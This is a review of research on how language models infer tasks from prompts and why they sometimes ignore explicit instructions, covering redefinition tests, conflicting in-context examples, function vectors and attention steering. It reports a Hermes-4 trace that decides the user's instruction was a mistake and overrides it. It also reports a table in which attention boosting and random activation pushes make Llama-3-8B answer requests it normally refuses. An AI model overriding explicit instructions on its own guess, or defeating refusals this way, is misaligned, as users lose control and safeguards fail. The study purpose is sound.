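This only helps if real models accept definitions. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested this on one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They formed all 870 ordered pairs of 30 common English words. For each pair, they told the model to interpret one word as if it were the other, gave it an unfinished sentence, and recorded the probability of each word as the continuation.

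The paper illustrates its averages with the words "letter" and "mouse". Without a redefinition, the model gave "mouse" an 18% probability and "letter" 0% as the next word after "The cat chased the tiny gray". When instructed to read "letter" as "mouse", it gave "letter" 59% and "mouse" 2%. The probabilities didn't flip for sentences where the new meaning made no sense, so the model used the redefinition selectively.

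The researchers then placed one more sentence between the redefinition and the unfinished sentence, without explaining its purpose. This added sentence made little difference when no redefinition came before it, but when one did, its effect depended on how it related to the redefinition.

| Relation | Redefinition | Sentence that follows | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | "letter" means mouse | "The letter eats crumbs" | The cat still chases a "letter", with almost no change |
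| Contradicting | "mouse" means letter | "The letter eats crumbs" | The redefinition had people posting a "mouse"; now they post a "letter" |
| Competing | "letter" means mouse | "The mouse eats crumbs" | The cat goes back to chasing a "mouse" |
| Compatible | "mouse" means letter | "The mouse eats crumbs" | "Mouse" becomes less likely as the thing people post, but "letter" doesn't rise to match |

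In two of the four relations, a single sentence was enough to reverse an explicit instruction. The competing case should worry the hospital, because its system prompt may say that "summarize" means "write the handover", but the log below may contain an entry such as "Consultant's summary: comfortable, no concerns", which uses a closely related word in its ordinary sense.

A tendency to repeat whichever word the model has just seen would be a simpler explanation, and it may contribute, but it can't account for the whole pattern. It fits both reversals, which favour the word in the added sentence. In the compatible case, however, the added sentence contains "mouse" and yet "mouse" becomes less likely. In the control without a redefinition, "The letter eats crumbs" raised the probability of "mouse" by five percentage points and left that of "letter" almost unchanged.

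The test may not measure whether the model obeys, because the instruction concerns how to interpret a word, while the test records which word the model writes. Goworek and Dubossarsky tried four other wordings of the instruction on 56 of the pairs. One told the model to change only how it read the words, not how it produced them. A model that followed that wording exactly would not have changed its completions, but they report the same qualitative pattern for every wording.

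The study covers one model, which answered without reasoning first. The 30 words it tested include verbs such as "run" and "build" but none that people commonly use to give a chatbot its task. A redefined "summarize" would have to replace a whole procedure, whereas a redefined "letter" only has to fill a gap in a sentence.

### More evidence, or the same evidence again

A hospital that doesn't want to define words might try repeating its rule instead. Whether repetition should help depends on where the copies come from. Tong and colleagues write the probability of a prompt with N examples, given a task, as

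p(prompt | task) = p(instruction | task) × p(query | task) × p(example 1 | task) × … × p(example N | task)

The instruction contributes one factor, however many times it appears, because somebody chose its wording once and then copied it. If different people had worded it separately for each example, each wording would add its own factor. By this reasoning, pasting the hospital's rule into the prompt three times leaves the odds at 20 to 1. The prompt could instead include three independent clues, such as a column for times, a note that the next nurse has no log, and last night's handover as an example. If each clue counts for 5 to 1, together they count for 125 to 1, which outweighs a word that counts for 30 to 1.

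To test whether a model can learn this distinction, Tong and colleagues trained very small models on arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 16. The only example in each prompt was that 0 and 0 give 0, which is true of addition, subtraction and multiplication, so only the instructions could identify the task. The researchers varied how many instructions the prompt contained and how many were distinct. In models whose training data mixed copies with independent instructions, each extra distinct instruction moved the prediction in the expected direction, but extra copies had no statistically detectable effect.

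The effect is tiny, however. Each distinct instruction changed the models' log-odds by 0.0003, whereas exact Bayesian updating would have changed them by about 2.6. The estimate for copies was larger, at 0.0012, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The experiment shows that training can make a model slightly sensitive to the difference between distinct instructions and copies, but not that models count evidence correctly. It also gives a hospital no reason to expect that repeating a rule is useless, and *The Compliance Gap* found much higher compliance when the prompt repeated an instruction.

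Tong and colleagues tested a full-sized model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, on a problem closer to that of task words. They gave it examples of three-digit addition that had the sum as the answer but showed the wrong operator. The operator was always "×" in one version and varied at random among "×", "/" and "−" in the other. As the number of examples rose to 50, the model's predictions became steadier when the operator was always "×" but kept fluctuating when it varied. A multiplication sign is a very strong cue, yet consistent examples seem to have taught the model a new meaning for it. The test used one fixed sum and measured how much the probabilities moved, so it is only weak evidence of how reliable the new meaning was.

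More text in the framing helps only if it distinguishes between the candidate tasks. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", and a hundred examples of that kind would not show which rule is meant. A single "Australia → Sydney" would, because Sydney is the largest city but not the capital. In another of Tong and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-235B-A22B had to name the sport associated with a country. It got 60% right when given eight examples that fitted only one rule, but 20% when the eight examples fitted several rules, slightly less than with two examples that fitted several.

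The same reasoning applies to a system prompt. "Be accurate and professional" is about as likely to appear above a request for an overview as above a request for a handover, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it barely changes the odds. "The next nurse will not have the log" is much more informative because it is much more likely to appear above a request for a handover.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide better evidence that real models add up clues roughly as Bayes' rule requires. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions with yes-or-no answers in the style of some persona, such as a narcissist, and measured the probability that it would answer the next question in character. The probability changed slowly at first, rose steeply around 50% and then levelled off, as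 one would expect if each example adds to the log-odds. They also pushed the model's internal activations towards the persona, which shifted the curve by an amount their formula could predict. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 on held-out data. Those data came from other strengths of the same push on the same personas, so the result confirms the shape of the curve but doesn't show that the formula would work for a new task.

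Small prompt edits have the most effect in the steep middle of the curve. In the worked example, the odds of 20 to 30 are close to even, so a slightly stronger sentence could change what the model usually does. At a probability of 13% or 95%, the same edit would have little effect.

Bigelow and colleagues also found that the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. In their formula, N examples count as N raised to a power below one. If that power were one half, 100 examples would have ten times the weight of one. The square-root discount in the worked example has a similar form but applies to the framing, and these experiments didn't test whether models discount framing.

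The order of conflicting instructions strongly affects which one a model follows, although simply multiplying the odds implies that it shouldn't, since 20 × 1/30 is the same as 1/30 × 20. *Position, Role or Label?* tested 14 open models and found that they followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when the lines were in separate messages. A Bayesian account can treat order as evidence, because people who change their minds send the new instruction later. That would explain the drop for separate messages, but not why models favor the first line within a single message. At most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of the two lines flagged the conflict or hedged.

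### Examples that contradict the instruction

In a long conversation, a model's own earlier answers are part of the evidence it uses to infer the task. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measures how many contrary answers it takes to override an explicit instruction. In each test, a user asks for one behaviour throughout the conversation, such as translating every question into Russian. The conversation then includes 1 to 50 inserted exchanges in which the assistant does something else, such as translating into French, before the model answers a new question. The study covered 13 models and 16 instructions, some of which required the same short phrase every time, while others required a full response in a certain language, style or programming language.

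On tasks that needed a full response, the models followed the instruction 43% of the time, averaged over all conversation lengths. Llama 3.3 70B followed it 70% of the time and Hermes-4 70B only 4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was following it half the time or less after two contrary exchanges, Claude Opus 4.6 after 22, and GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, after 43. Scores on a general test of scientific knowledge didn't reliably predict which models would keep following the instruction.

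Hermes-4 can write out its reasoning, and one of its traces seems to fit the hidden-task account. After 43 French translations, the model noted that the user had asked for Russian, switched between the two interpretations several times, and concluded that "the user might have intended French, and the initial instruction was a mistake." It then answered in French. The inference is reasonable, because people do make mistakes in their instructions, and they usually object well before an assistant has repeated the same error 43 times.

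In another trace, the instruction was to answer "USA" to every question, but the earlier replies were all "EU". The model reasoned that those replies were mistakes and that every answer from then on should be "USA", but it then wrote "EU". Nothing in that reasoning supports "EU", so the repeated answers seem to have influenced the output without going through it.

Models also followed the instruction less often when the required reply was a fixed phrase (27% of the time) than when it was a full response (43%). Camassa and Shiller ran two more conditions on three models to find out why. Asking for a one-word classification of each question, which forced the model to read the question, raised the average only from 39% to 43%. Asking for a few sentences of random facts, with the question ignored, gave rates of 57% to 69%. Varying the text therefore helped models keep following the instruction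 much more than making them read the question did. If models were counting evidence, identical replies would probably not influence them more than varied ones. Camassa and Shiller suggest that single repeated words activate parts of the model that copy earlier text, but they didn't examine the models' internals.

They also tried telling the models that the earlier replies had been put there artificially. An ideal reasoner would then disregard those replies, because a planted reply isn't evidence of what the user wants. Five of six models followed the instruction more often. Gemma-3 12B rose from 14% to 54%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose only from 37% to 46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 7% to 11%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%, which the researchers attribute to noise in a small sample. The improvements are hard to interpret because the same message also included a reminder to follow the instruction.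 Telling models that the replies were planted evidently helps some of them, but it doesn't eliminate the replies' influence.

Reasoning helped more. With it switched on, Hermes-4 rose from 4% to 60% on full responses and GPT-5.2 from 57% to 92%.

A hospital can introduce contrary replies into a conversation by accident. If a nurse works through eight patients in one conversation and the model answers the first three requests with general overviews, those overviews become examples for the fourth. Starting a new conversation for each patient would remove them. Real conversations differ from these experiments in other ways, as Camassa and Shiller acknowledge, and a nurse would probably object before the model had given fifty wrong answers.

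### Is a template error rational?

If the hidden-task account is right, a template error might be a reasonable guess that happened to be wrong. This requires that the task word predicted the usual response better than the framing did in the training data, that the model combines the two kinds of evidence correctly, and that the prompts it receives in use resemble the ones it trained on. If all three hold, a model that assigns a 60% probability to the general summary has made no mistake, even though the nurse wanted something else.

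The premise that the model combines the evidence correctly is the weakest. The worked example assumed that people who want a handover type "summarize" 2% of the time in every setting. That might be true of requests in general, but on a ward whose assistant exists to write handovers, a nurse has little reason to name the document. Suppose that 40% of the nurses there who want a handover type "summarize". The word then favours a general summary by only 1.5 to 1, and the probability of a handover is 93% without any definition. A model that had learned how often the word and the framing occur together would reach that figure. A model that uses the 2% is applying a general statistic where it doesn't hold, at best because its training data contained too few wards.

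The model would also need to weigh how bad each mistake would be, even if its probabilities were correct. Suppose that omitting a pending action is ten times as bad as giving a full list to someone who wanted an overview. Writing the handover is then the better choice whenever the probability that the user wants one is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Both the 40% and the discounted 13% are above that threshold. Training on typical responses mainly teaches a model to predict the most likely task, rather than to choose the best response.

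A deeper objection is that the hospital told the model to keep every pending action with its time, and meant this as an instruction rather than a clue about the task. An employee wouldn't weigh that instruction against how often people elsewhere use "summarize" to mean something shorter. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) scores models by this standard. It gives a model the same input twice, once with the usual instruction for a task and once with a clearly defined alternative. If the model gives the usual answer both times, the second answer counts as ignoring the instruction, however common the usual task is.

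*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) turns the idea into a training method. In its training examples, a high-priority and a low-priority instruction ask for different tasks, and the model learns to treat the first as a function and the second as data for that function to process. A model trained this way would treat the hospital's rule as the operation to perform and the nurse's message, including the word "summarize", as the input, regardless of how often that word appears in other people's requests.

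A Bayesian can treat an instruction as very strong evidence. Hardly anyone who wants a general overview writes "keep every pending action with its time", so that sentence might favour a handover by 1,000 to 1. Combined with a word that favours an overview by 30 to 1, it would still give the handover a probability of 97%. For a single request, this is hard to distinguish from obedience. The two views predict different behaviour when contrary cues accumulate, because enough of them will eventually outweigh any finite ratio, while an instruction that works as a function should hold regardless. In Camassa and Shiller's experiments, contrary examples eventually outweighed a plain instruction in nearly every model, so the Bayesian view better describes how those models behave, though that doesn't make it the right standard for judging them.

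The objection also applies to only part of the hospital's framing. "Keep every pending action with its time" is an order, and a model should follow it without weighing it against the habits of other users. But "The next nurse will see only what the assistant writes" is a statement of fact, so the model has to treat it as evidence and work out what follows from it.

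## How the task is represented inside the model

If a model infers a hidden task from its prompt, something inside it should represent that task, and changing the representation should change the response even when the prompt stays the same. Researchers have found representations of this kind, mostly for small tasks such as giving the opposite of a word.

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its *hidden state*, and updates that list in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, the attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, a second component processes it further, and the layer adds both results to the hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final hidden state. Information about the task, whether from "Summarize this" or from the hospital's system prompt, has to reach that hidden state to affect the next word.

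### Extracting a task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the model's representation of the task at that position. Their prompts showed a task without naming it, for instance by listing words with their opposites and ending with a new word whose opposite was missing. The method has four steps.

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, keep the ones it answers correctly, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
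2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer reveal the task. Run the model on these prompts, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises. Repeat this for every head.
3. Take the heads with the largest effects across tasks and add up their average outputs for this task. The sum is the task's *function vector*.
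4. Add the vector to the last token's hidden state in a prompt that gives no examples, and see whether the model performs the task.

The second step measures, for each head,

effect = p(right answer | shuffled examples, head's output replaced) − p(right answer | shuffled examples)

A head scores well only if its output helps produce the right answer, so this step excludes heads that are active during the task but don't help produce it.

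Todd and colleagues built the vectors for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from ten of its 448 attention heads. They tested six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French. Given a word and no examples, GPT-J completed the task 5.5% of the time without the vector and 57.5% of the time with it. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, adding the vector raised the figure from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages cover only the items the model could answer with ten examples in its prompt, so they measure how well the vector triggers an ability the model already has.

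A vector for antonyms doesn't contain any particular answer, because the same vector yields a different word for each input. It also stops working when inserted in the late layers, which suggests that it starts a computation that later layers carry out. *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* reports a related result, that switching off some attention heads made models perform particular tasks without an instruction.

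Todd and colleagues ran one test that comes close to a conflict between two tasks. They inserted the antonym vector while GPT-J was completing ordinary sentences, one of which was "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". GPT-J produced an antonym 53% of the time, although the sentence called for a synonym. With four sentences that didn't mention synonyms, the rate was between 46% and 68%, so the word "synonym" seems to have done little to reduce the vector's effect.

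An internal task signal can therefore override a word that names a different task. In a template error, however, both signals come from the prompt and compete as they pass to the last token. In this experiment, the researchers bypassed that competition by inserting one signal directly into the hidden state. GPT-J also had no instruction tuning, so it was probably less likely than a chat model to treat "synonym" as a request.

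### Instructions and examples use different heads

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from examples to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". The researchers had a large model write candidate instructions for 50 sets of simple tasks and kept the five that worked best for each. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so in the second step they replaced it with text unrelated to the task: random tokens, Wikipedia passages and instructions for other tasks, matched to the original for probability.

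In the best models, adding one of the resulting vectors to a prompt without instructions or examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. A few words of instruction can therefore create a compact representation that is enough to start a task.

However, instructions and examples left different traces. For each model, the researchers compared the 20 most influential heads for instructions with the 20 most influential for examples. The two sets shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap was small but larger than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would share fewer than one on average.

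The heads for examples also had much larger individual effects, which suggests that models use a few heads to infer a task from examples and more heads to infer it from an instruction. Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using the heads found with one kind of prompt and those heads' average outputs on the other kind. All the mixed vectors worked less well than the originals. In most tests, though, the heads found with instructions carried useful information about examples, while the heads found with examples carried less about instructions.

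Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well. Part of the gain evidently comes from the larger size of the combined vector, which weakens the evidence that the two vectors contain different information.

Camassa and Shiller found that contrary examples can override a plain instruction, which would make sense if examples act through a few powerful heads. But Davidson and colleagues didn't test this conflict, because their examples and instructions always specified the same task. They also didn't compare two instructions in the same prompt, which is the situation in the hospital. They note that they can't prove models lack a common representation, since another method might find one.

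The researchers also compared models at different stages of training, which is relevant to where task templates come from. Vectors from instructions were much more effective in models with instruction tuning and preference training than in base models. In OLMo-2, which is available at each stage of its training, these vectors became more effective after instruction tuning and again after preference training, while a final stage of reinforcement learning changed little. Vectors from examples already worked in the base model.

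The researchers then took instruction vectors from the fully trained models and inserted them into the corresponding base models. Three base models became nearly as accurate as the trained versions were with the same vectors, but the Llama-3.2 models gained little or nothing. At least those three base models could therefore already do the tasks once a vector specified which one. Later training seems to have improved the link from an instruction to the task, and a task template depends on that same link.

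### The same task in other words

A function vector for "summarize" would be of little use if it worked only with the exact prompt it came from. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested how well a vector taken from one wording of a task works with another, using 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight wordings, such as "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?", which gave 4,032 combinations of source wording, target wording and model.

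Accuracy barely dropped for most tasks. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, antonym vectors scored 74% both with their own wording and with the other wordings. Past-tense vectors fell from 89% to 79%, and English-to-Spanish vectors fell the most, from 83% to 66%. Moving between styles, for example from a question to a formula, made no measurable difference. Nadaf reports the best result across all layers and eight strengths of the push, so these figures are all somewhat inflated.

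This seems to suggest that the model represents the task independently of the words that name it, but the way Nadaf made the vectors weakens that conclusion. Each vector is the difference between the average hidden state on prompts with worked examples and the average on prompts without them. Both kinds of prompt name the task, so the subtraction probably removes much of the wording's contribution and keeps what the examples add. The target prompts also name the task, so a vector that carried only "answer with a single word" might help with every wording.

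The study also doesn't show what happens when the wording and the purpose disagree, because every wording named the task that the vector was meant to induce. If "summarize", "sum this up" and "give me the gist" all lead to one internal task, changing the verb wouldn't prevent a template error. Nadaf's results make this plausible but don't establish it.

Nadaf also converted intermediate hidden states directly into predictions of the next token, a common way to see what a model is about to write. When the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had to name capital cities, inserting a vector made up to 88% of its answers correct. Yet at every intermediate layer, the right city was among the ten most likely tokens in at most 8% of cases. A vector can thus control the response even when this method rarely reveals the answer in the intermediate layers, so researchers who want to know which task a model is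 performing will usually have to intervene and see what changes.

### When the task takes effect

A representation can contain information about a task without making the model perform it. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether representations identified the task and whether they made the model perform it, using Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters (*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*). Their prompts consisted of examples in a fixed layout, with "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer.

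Researchers trained simple classifiers to identify which of 14 tasks a prompt was showing from a single token's hidden state. Once the prompt contained a complete example, the classifiers were almost always right, even at tokens such as "Q" that look the same in every task. The researchers then copied one token's hidden state into the same position in a prompt without examples, to test whether that state was enough to make the model perform the task. This worked for the colon just before the answer, but failed almost completely on most tasks for the other formatting tokens.

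Information about the task was therefore present throughout the prompt, but it didn't take a form that could start the task until just before the model answered. In the hospital example, a classifier might detect the handover framing at every line of the log, and the model could still start writing an overview. Finding the framing in the hidden states would show that the model had retained it, but not that it affected the response.

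When the model had to do something different to each of several words, such as give the antonym of the first and translate the second, the state copied from the colon supported only the first operation. Representations of the later operations formed at the commas before their answers. When the model had to repeat a single operation, one copied state was sometimes enough for the whole response.

A handover note with nine items is far longer than three words, so a model may need to re-establish its task many times while writing one. The text it has already written presumably helps, though it could also reinforce a mistaken version of the task. However, Li, Campbell and colleagues used examples rather than instructions, and warn that their findings may not extend to natural language. Even among their simple tasks, copying a single state worked poorly for counting the colours or fruits in a list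 of three words. Preparing a handover involves finding and keeping track of pending actions, so the model's representation of that task may be spread over many tokens and layers.

### How training changes attention to instructions

If instruction tuning strengthens the link between an instruction and a task, a tuned model's responses should depend more on the words of the instruction. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared LLaMA, a base model, with Vicuna, a version of it trained on conversations. They defined the influence of a prompt word on a response word as

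influence = p(response word | preceding text) − p(response word | preceding text without the prompt word)

They estimated this difference with a faster method and scored each prompt word higher if it influenced many words of the response. On a set of 80 varied requests, the instructions scored 1.34 on average for Vicuna and 1.18 for LLaMA. The gap was larger and statistically clearer on two other sets. Among Vicuna's responses, instructions scored 1.46 when the model had followed them and 0.93 when it hadn't.

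The link with compliance is a correlation. A response that follows an instruction will depend on its words, so the higher score could be part of following the instruction rather than the cause of it. For template errors, a bigger limitation is that Wu and colleagues counted background information as part of the instruction, so "Summarize this" and the hospital's explanation about the next nurse would both have contributed to the same score.

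They also found that after tuning, attention heads captured more associations involving instruction verbs, especially in the lower and middle layers, with no similar increase for common verbs. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, measured how an instruction verb affects the way models read the text that follows it. They put "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:" before ordinary sentences, and compared how the models distributed attention within each sentence with and without the request.

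The requests changed the attention patterns of LLaMA and of two tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna. The change shrank in LLaMA's deeper layers but grew in those of the tuned models. Five random words in place of the request had no such effect. A task word can therefore alter how a model processes the material as well as what it writes. This depends on where the word appears, because a model reads from left to right. A system prompt placed before a nurse's log can change how the model processes the entries, but a "Summarize this" placed after the log can't.

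Both studies date from 2023 and used early models. The OLMo-2 results support them indirectly, since instruction vectors became more effective at the same stages of training. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the heads behind those vectors should respond strongly to the words of an instruction, but they did not test this.

### Raising attention to the instruction

Attention steering tests more directly whether attention to an instruction affects compliance. Researchers increase the attention a model gives to certain tokens while it writes, without changing the prompt or the model's weights. If compliance rises, too little attention was at least part of the problem.

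Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, developed a simple version called InstaBoost. Before a head turns its raw scores into attention weights, the method adds a constant B to the score of every instruction token. This multiplies the instruction's weight by M = eᴮ relative to everything else. If the instruction had a share a of a head's attention, its new share is

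M × a / (M × a + 1 − a)

With M = 5, an instruction that had 10% of a head's attention would get 36%. The log-odds of attention to the instruction versus the rest of the prompt always rise by B.

They compared it with two earlier methods. Spotlight, which Venkateswaran and Contractor introduced in 2025, raises attention to the instruction whenever its share falls below a chosen target. PASTA selects a group of heads and reduces their attention to everything except the instruction. The table gives success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over the tasks of each type.

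| Type of task | No instruction | Instruction only | PASTA | Spotlight | InstaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing an emotion | 4.3% | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adopting an AI persona | 16.0% | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Answering questions correctly | 59.0% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Avoiding toxic text | 5.0% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Answering requests it normally refuses | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 59.4% |

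The emotion tasks provide the clearest evidence that attention matters. The instruction alone worked 69% of the time, and all three methods improved on that rate by more than the margin of error. None of the methods helped with answering questions or avoiding toxic text, so those failures must have had some other cause.

The last row looks like the most relevant to template errors, because a refusal is a standard response to a cue, but it is only weak evidence that the extra attention lets an instruction override that response. The researchers also pushed the model's hidden states in a random direction, and the model then answered 82.5% of the requests, so almost any disturbance may be enough to break a refusal.

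The comparison also favours InstaBoost in some ways. InstaBoost's developers ran it and produced the Spotlight figures themselves, rather than using Venkateswaran and Contractor's. They used separate examples to choose the strength of each boost, from a range that included M = 1, which leaves attention unchanged. Because they could turn the boost off, InstaBoost was unlikely to do much worse than the plain instruction.

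The shares of attention have to add up to one, so too much attention to the instruction leaves too little for the rest of the prompt. With Spotlight at a high setting, a model told to answer sadly responded to "How do you define art?" by describing its sadness and ignoring the question. With InstaBoost, responses stayed mostly relevant as its strength increased, though their relevance declined slightly and gradually.

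Guardieiro and colleagues explain both the gain and the cost with an idealised model in which rules from the instruction compete with rules from the rest of the prompt. If m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at some step, boosting multiplies the strength that the competing rules need to override the instruction by roughly

(m × eᴮ + k) / (m + k)

With one rule on each side and M = 5, the competing rule would need about three times its former strength. The boost also weakens rules in the rest of the prompt that the response needs. If a hospital boosted its sentence about pending actions, both the nurse's "Summarize this" and the log would lose influence. With a strong enough boost, the model could pay too little attention to the log entries and produce a response that has the form of a handover but omits actions.

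### Tracing a task word against its framing

None of these studies traces a conflict between a task word and its framing. Research on forbidden words examines a related conflict inside the model, but only over whether it uses a single word. In the studies of task representations, the prompt almost always specifies one task, and the right answer is usually a word or two. "Summarize" selects a procedure for a whole response, and an overview and a handover of the same log share many words. Guardieiro and colleagues tested longer responses, but they boosted the whole instruction at once, so their results can't separate the effect of a verb from the effect of explaining its purpose.

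To study the conflict between context and the word "summarize", researchers could write four versions of a prompt for each of several hundred invented nursing logs. The system prompt would either explain that the next nurse will see only the response or contain a neutral passage of the same length. The request would be either "Summarize this" or "Here is today's log". To check that the model can do both tasks, the researchers would confirm that it writes a handover when given the explanation and "Here is today's log", and an overview when given the neutral passage and "Summarize this". The version with both the explanation and "Summarize this" tests the conflict. The researchers would measure the number of pending actions in the response and the log-odds of it opening with a list rather than an overview.

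The next step would be to swap hidden states between versions. During a run on the conflicting prompt, the researchers would replace the hidden states at the request with those from the neutral request, one layer at a time. If the missing actions came back, that layer would be a place where the word "summarize" has its effect. They could also replace the hidden states at the framing with those from the neutral passage. If the response stayed the same, the framing was having no effect.

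The researchers should also test the last token before the response separately, because tasks seem to take effect there. They could copy its hidden state from the conflicting prompt into a prompt with a different log and no instructions. If the model then wrote an overview, the standard response to "summarize" had already overridden the context by that point. If it wrote a handover there but an overview in response to the original prompt, the override must happen later, perhaps in the first few words of the response. Because a task's influence can weaken as the model writes, they would need to repeat the test at the start of each sentence or list item. If copying the hidden state failed to transfer the task, the result would be inconclusive, because a handover may be too complex for one hidden state to encode.

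Attention steering could then test the framing and the task word separately. If the model had been giving too little weight to the sentence about the next nurse, raising attention to that sentence should bring pending actions back into the summary. Lowering attention to "Summarize" should have a similar effect if that word had been weakening the influence of the framing. The same boost on an unrelated sentence of equal length would serve as a control, because the refusal tests showed that even a random push can disrupt a standard response.

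## Explicit instructions that contradict the standard response

The hospital in the handover example never explicitly rules out an overview, but it could add a line such as "Do not write a general overview." Several groups have tested instructions like this, which directly contradict a model's usual response.

### Instructions that invert training habits

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is based on the habits of annotators, the people who write target responses for instruction tuning. The researchers had worked with annotation teams and noticed that annotators aim for responses that are correct, tidy and conventionally formatted. They listed these conventions and inverted each one to get eight types of question. For example, annotators put comments in code, so one type asks for code without comments.

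Experts wrote the first questions, and reviewers had to approve each one unanimously. Language models then generated many more, which experts checked. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, on subjects from law to biology. Other language models grade the responses using a rubric for each question. The first grader agreed with human experts 88% of the time, and choosing a separate grader and grading prompt for each type of question raised this to 98%.

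The table shows English scores, in per cent, for OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting, which did best overall, and for the open model Qwen3-235B with and without reasoning.

| Type of question | What the prompt contains | o3 | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question Correction | A flawed question, such as one whose options are all wrong | 56.7 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
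| Intentional Textual Flaws | A request for a set number of typing errors | 88.4 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without Comments | A request for code with no comments | 82.9 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Counter-Conventional Formatting | A request for ten pieces of advice with no list or paragraph breaks | 68.4 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Deliberately Incorrect Answers | Easy questions, some of which the model must get wrong | 78.9 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
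| Instructional Induction | A familiar kind of problem with an unfamiliar question at the end | 70.6 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Mid-turn Instruction Modification | An instruction that the user withdraws later in the same message | 84.6 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual Answering | A text with a false statement, and an order to answer only from the text | 82.1 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
| All types | | 75.7 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

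The weakest model, Qwen3-30B without reasoning, scored 30.4. Models that followed ordinary instructions well did not always do well on the inverted questions. IFEval, the older benchmark that this one is named after, tests instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. Qwen3-235B without reasoning came fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on the inverted questions. All of these models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best current models would do.

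The first version of *Inverse IFEval* (2025) includes some of the failures, and several are clear template errors. Doubao-1.6, a ByteDance model, was asked to answer five easy questions and get only one right, but it got all five right. Claude 4 Opus was asked for the weight of a car in a physics problem that had already given it as 1,500 kilograms. It set up equations of motion and arrived at 91 kilograms.

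Other failures are mistakes in carrying out the instruction. Asked to put three typing errors in a sentence, Claude 4 Opus put in four. It clearly followed the instruction to add errors but miscounted. A low score on that type of question can therefore mean either that a model ignored the instruction or that it followed it incorrectly.

In one example, the user asked for a summary of a text in no more than 50 words, then later in the same message told the model not to summarize the text but to repeat the text below and add three emojis. Claude 4 Opus summarized the first text and added emojis to the second. The researchers count this as a failure to drop the earlier instruction, but even an explicit "do not summarize" can be ambiguous, and the model may have interpreted it as applying only to the second text.

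When the researchers sampled 32 responses to each question and counted only the best, four of the five models in that test scored close to or above 90, much higher than their usual scores. This measure is generous, since one lucky response is enough. Still, the models could produce most of the required responses but did not do so reliably.

### Familiar problems with one condition changed

In a famous puzzle, each pair of newborn rabbits matures for a month and then produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...). *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim et al., 2025) changes the puzzle by making the first pair "permanently infertile", so the population can never grow. A model without reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as "trivial", assumed that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile,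 and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

The researchers collected 80 altered puzzles based on ten puzzle ideas, and 84 altered problems from two sets of difficult mathematics questions, AIME and MATH500. They meant each alteration to change the solution, so that a model that solved the familiar version would get the wrong answer.

A model can fail such a problem because it misses the changed condition, or because it notices the condition and then drops it. To tell these apart, the researchers measured

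accuracy after noticing = correct answers that reflect the condition / all answers that reflect the condition

A small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the condition. The table shows the puzzle results as percentages.

| Model | Noticed, no reasoning | Noticed, reasoning | Accuracy after noticing, no reasoning | Accuracy after noticing, reasoning |
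|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2 | 96.3 | 74.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.2 | 97.4 | 74.2 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 80.0 | 97.3 | 66.2 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1 | 94.1 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 65.9 |

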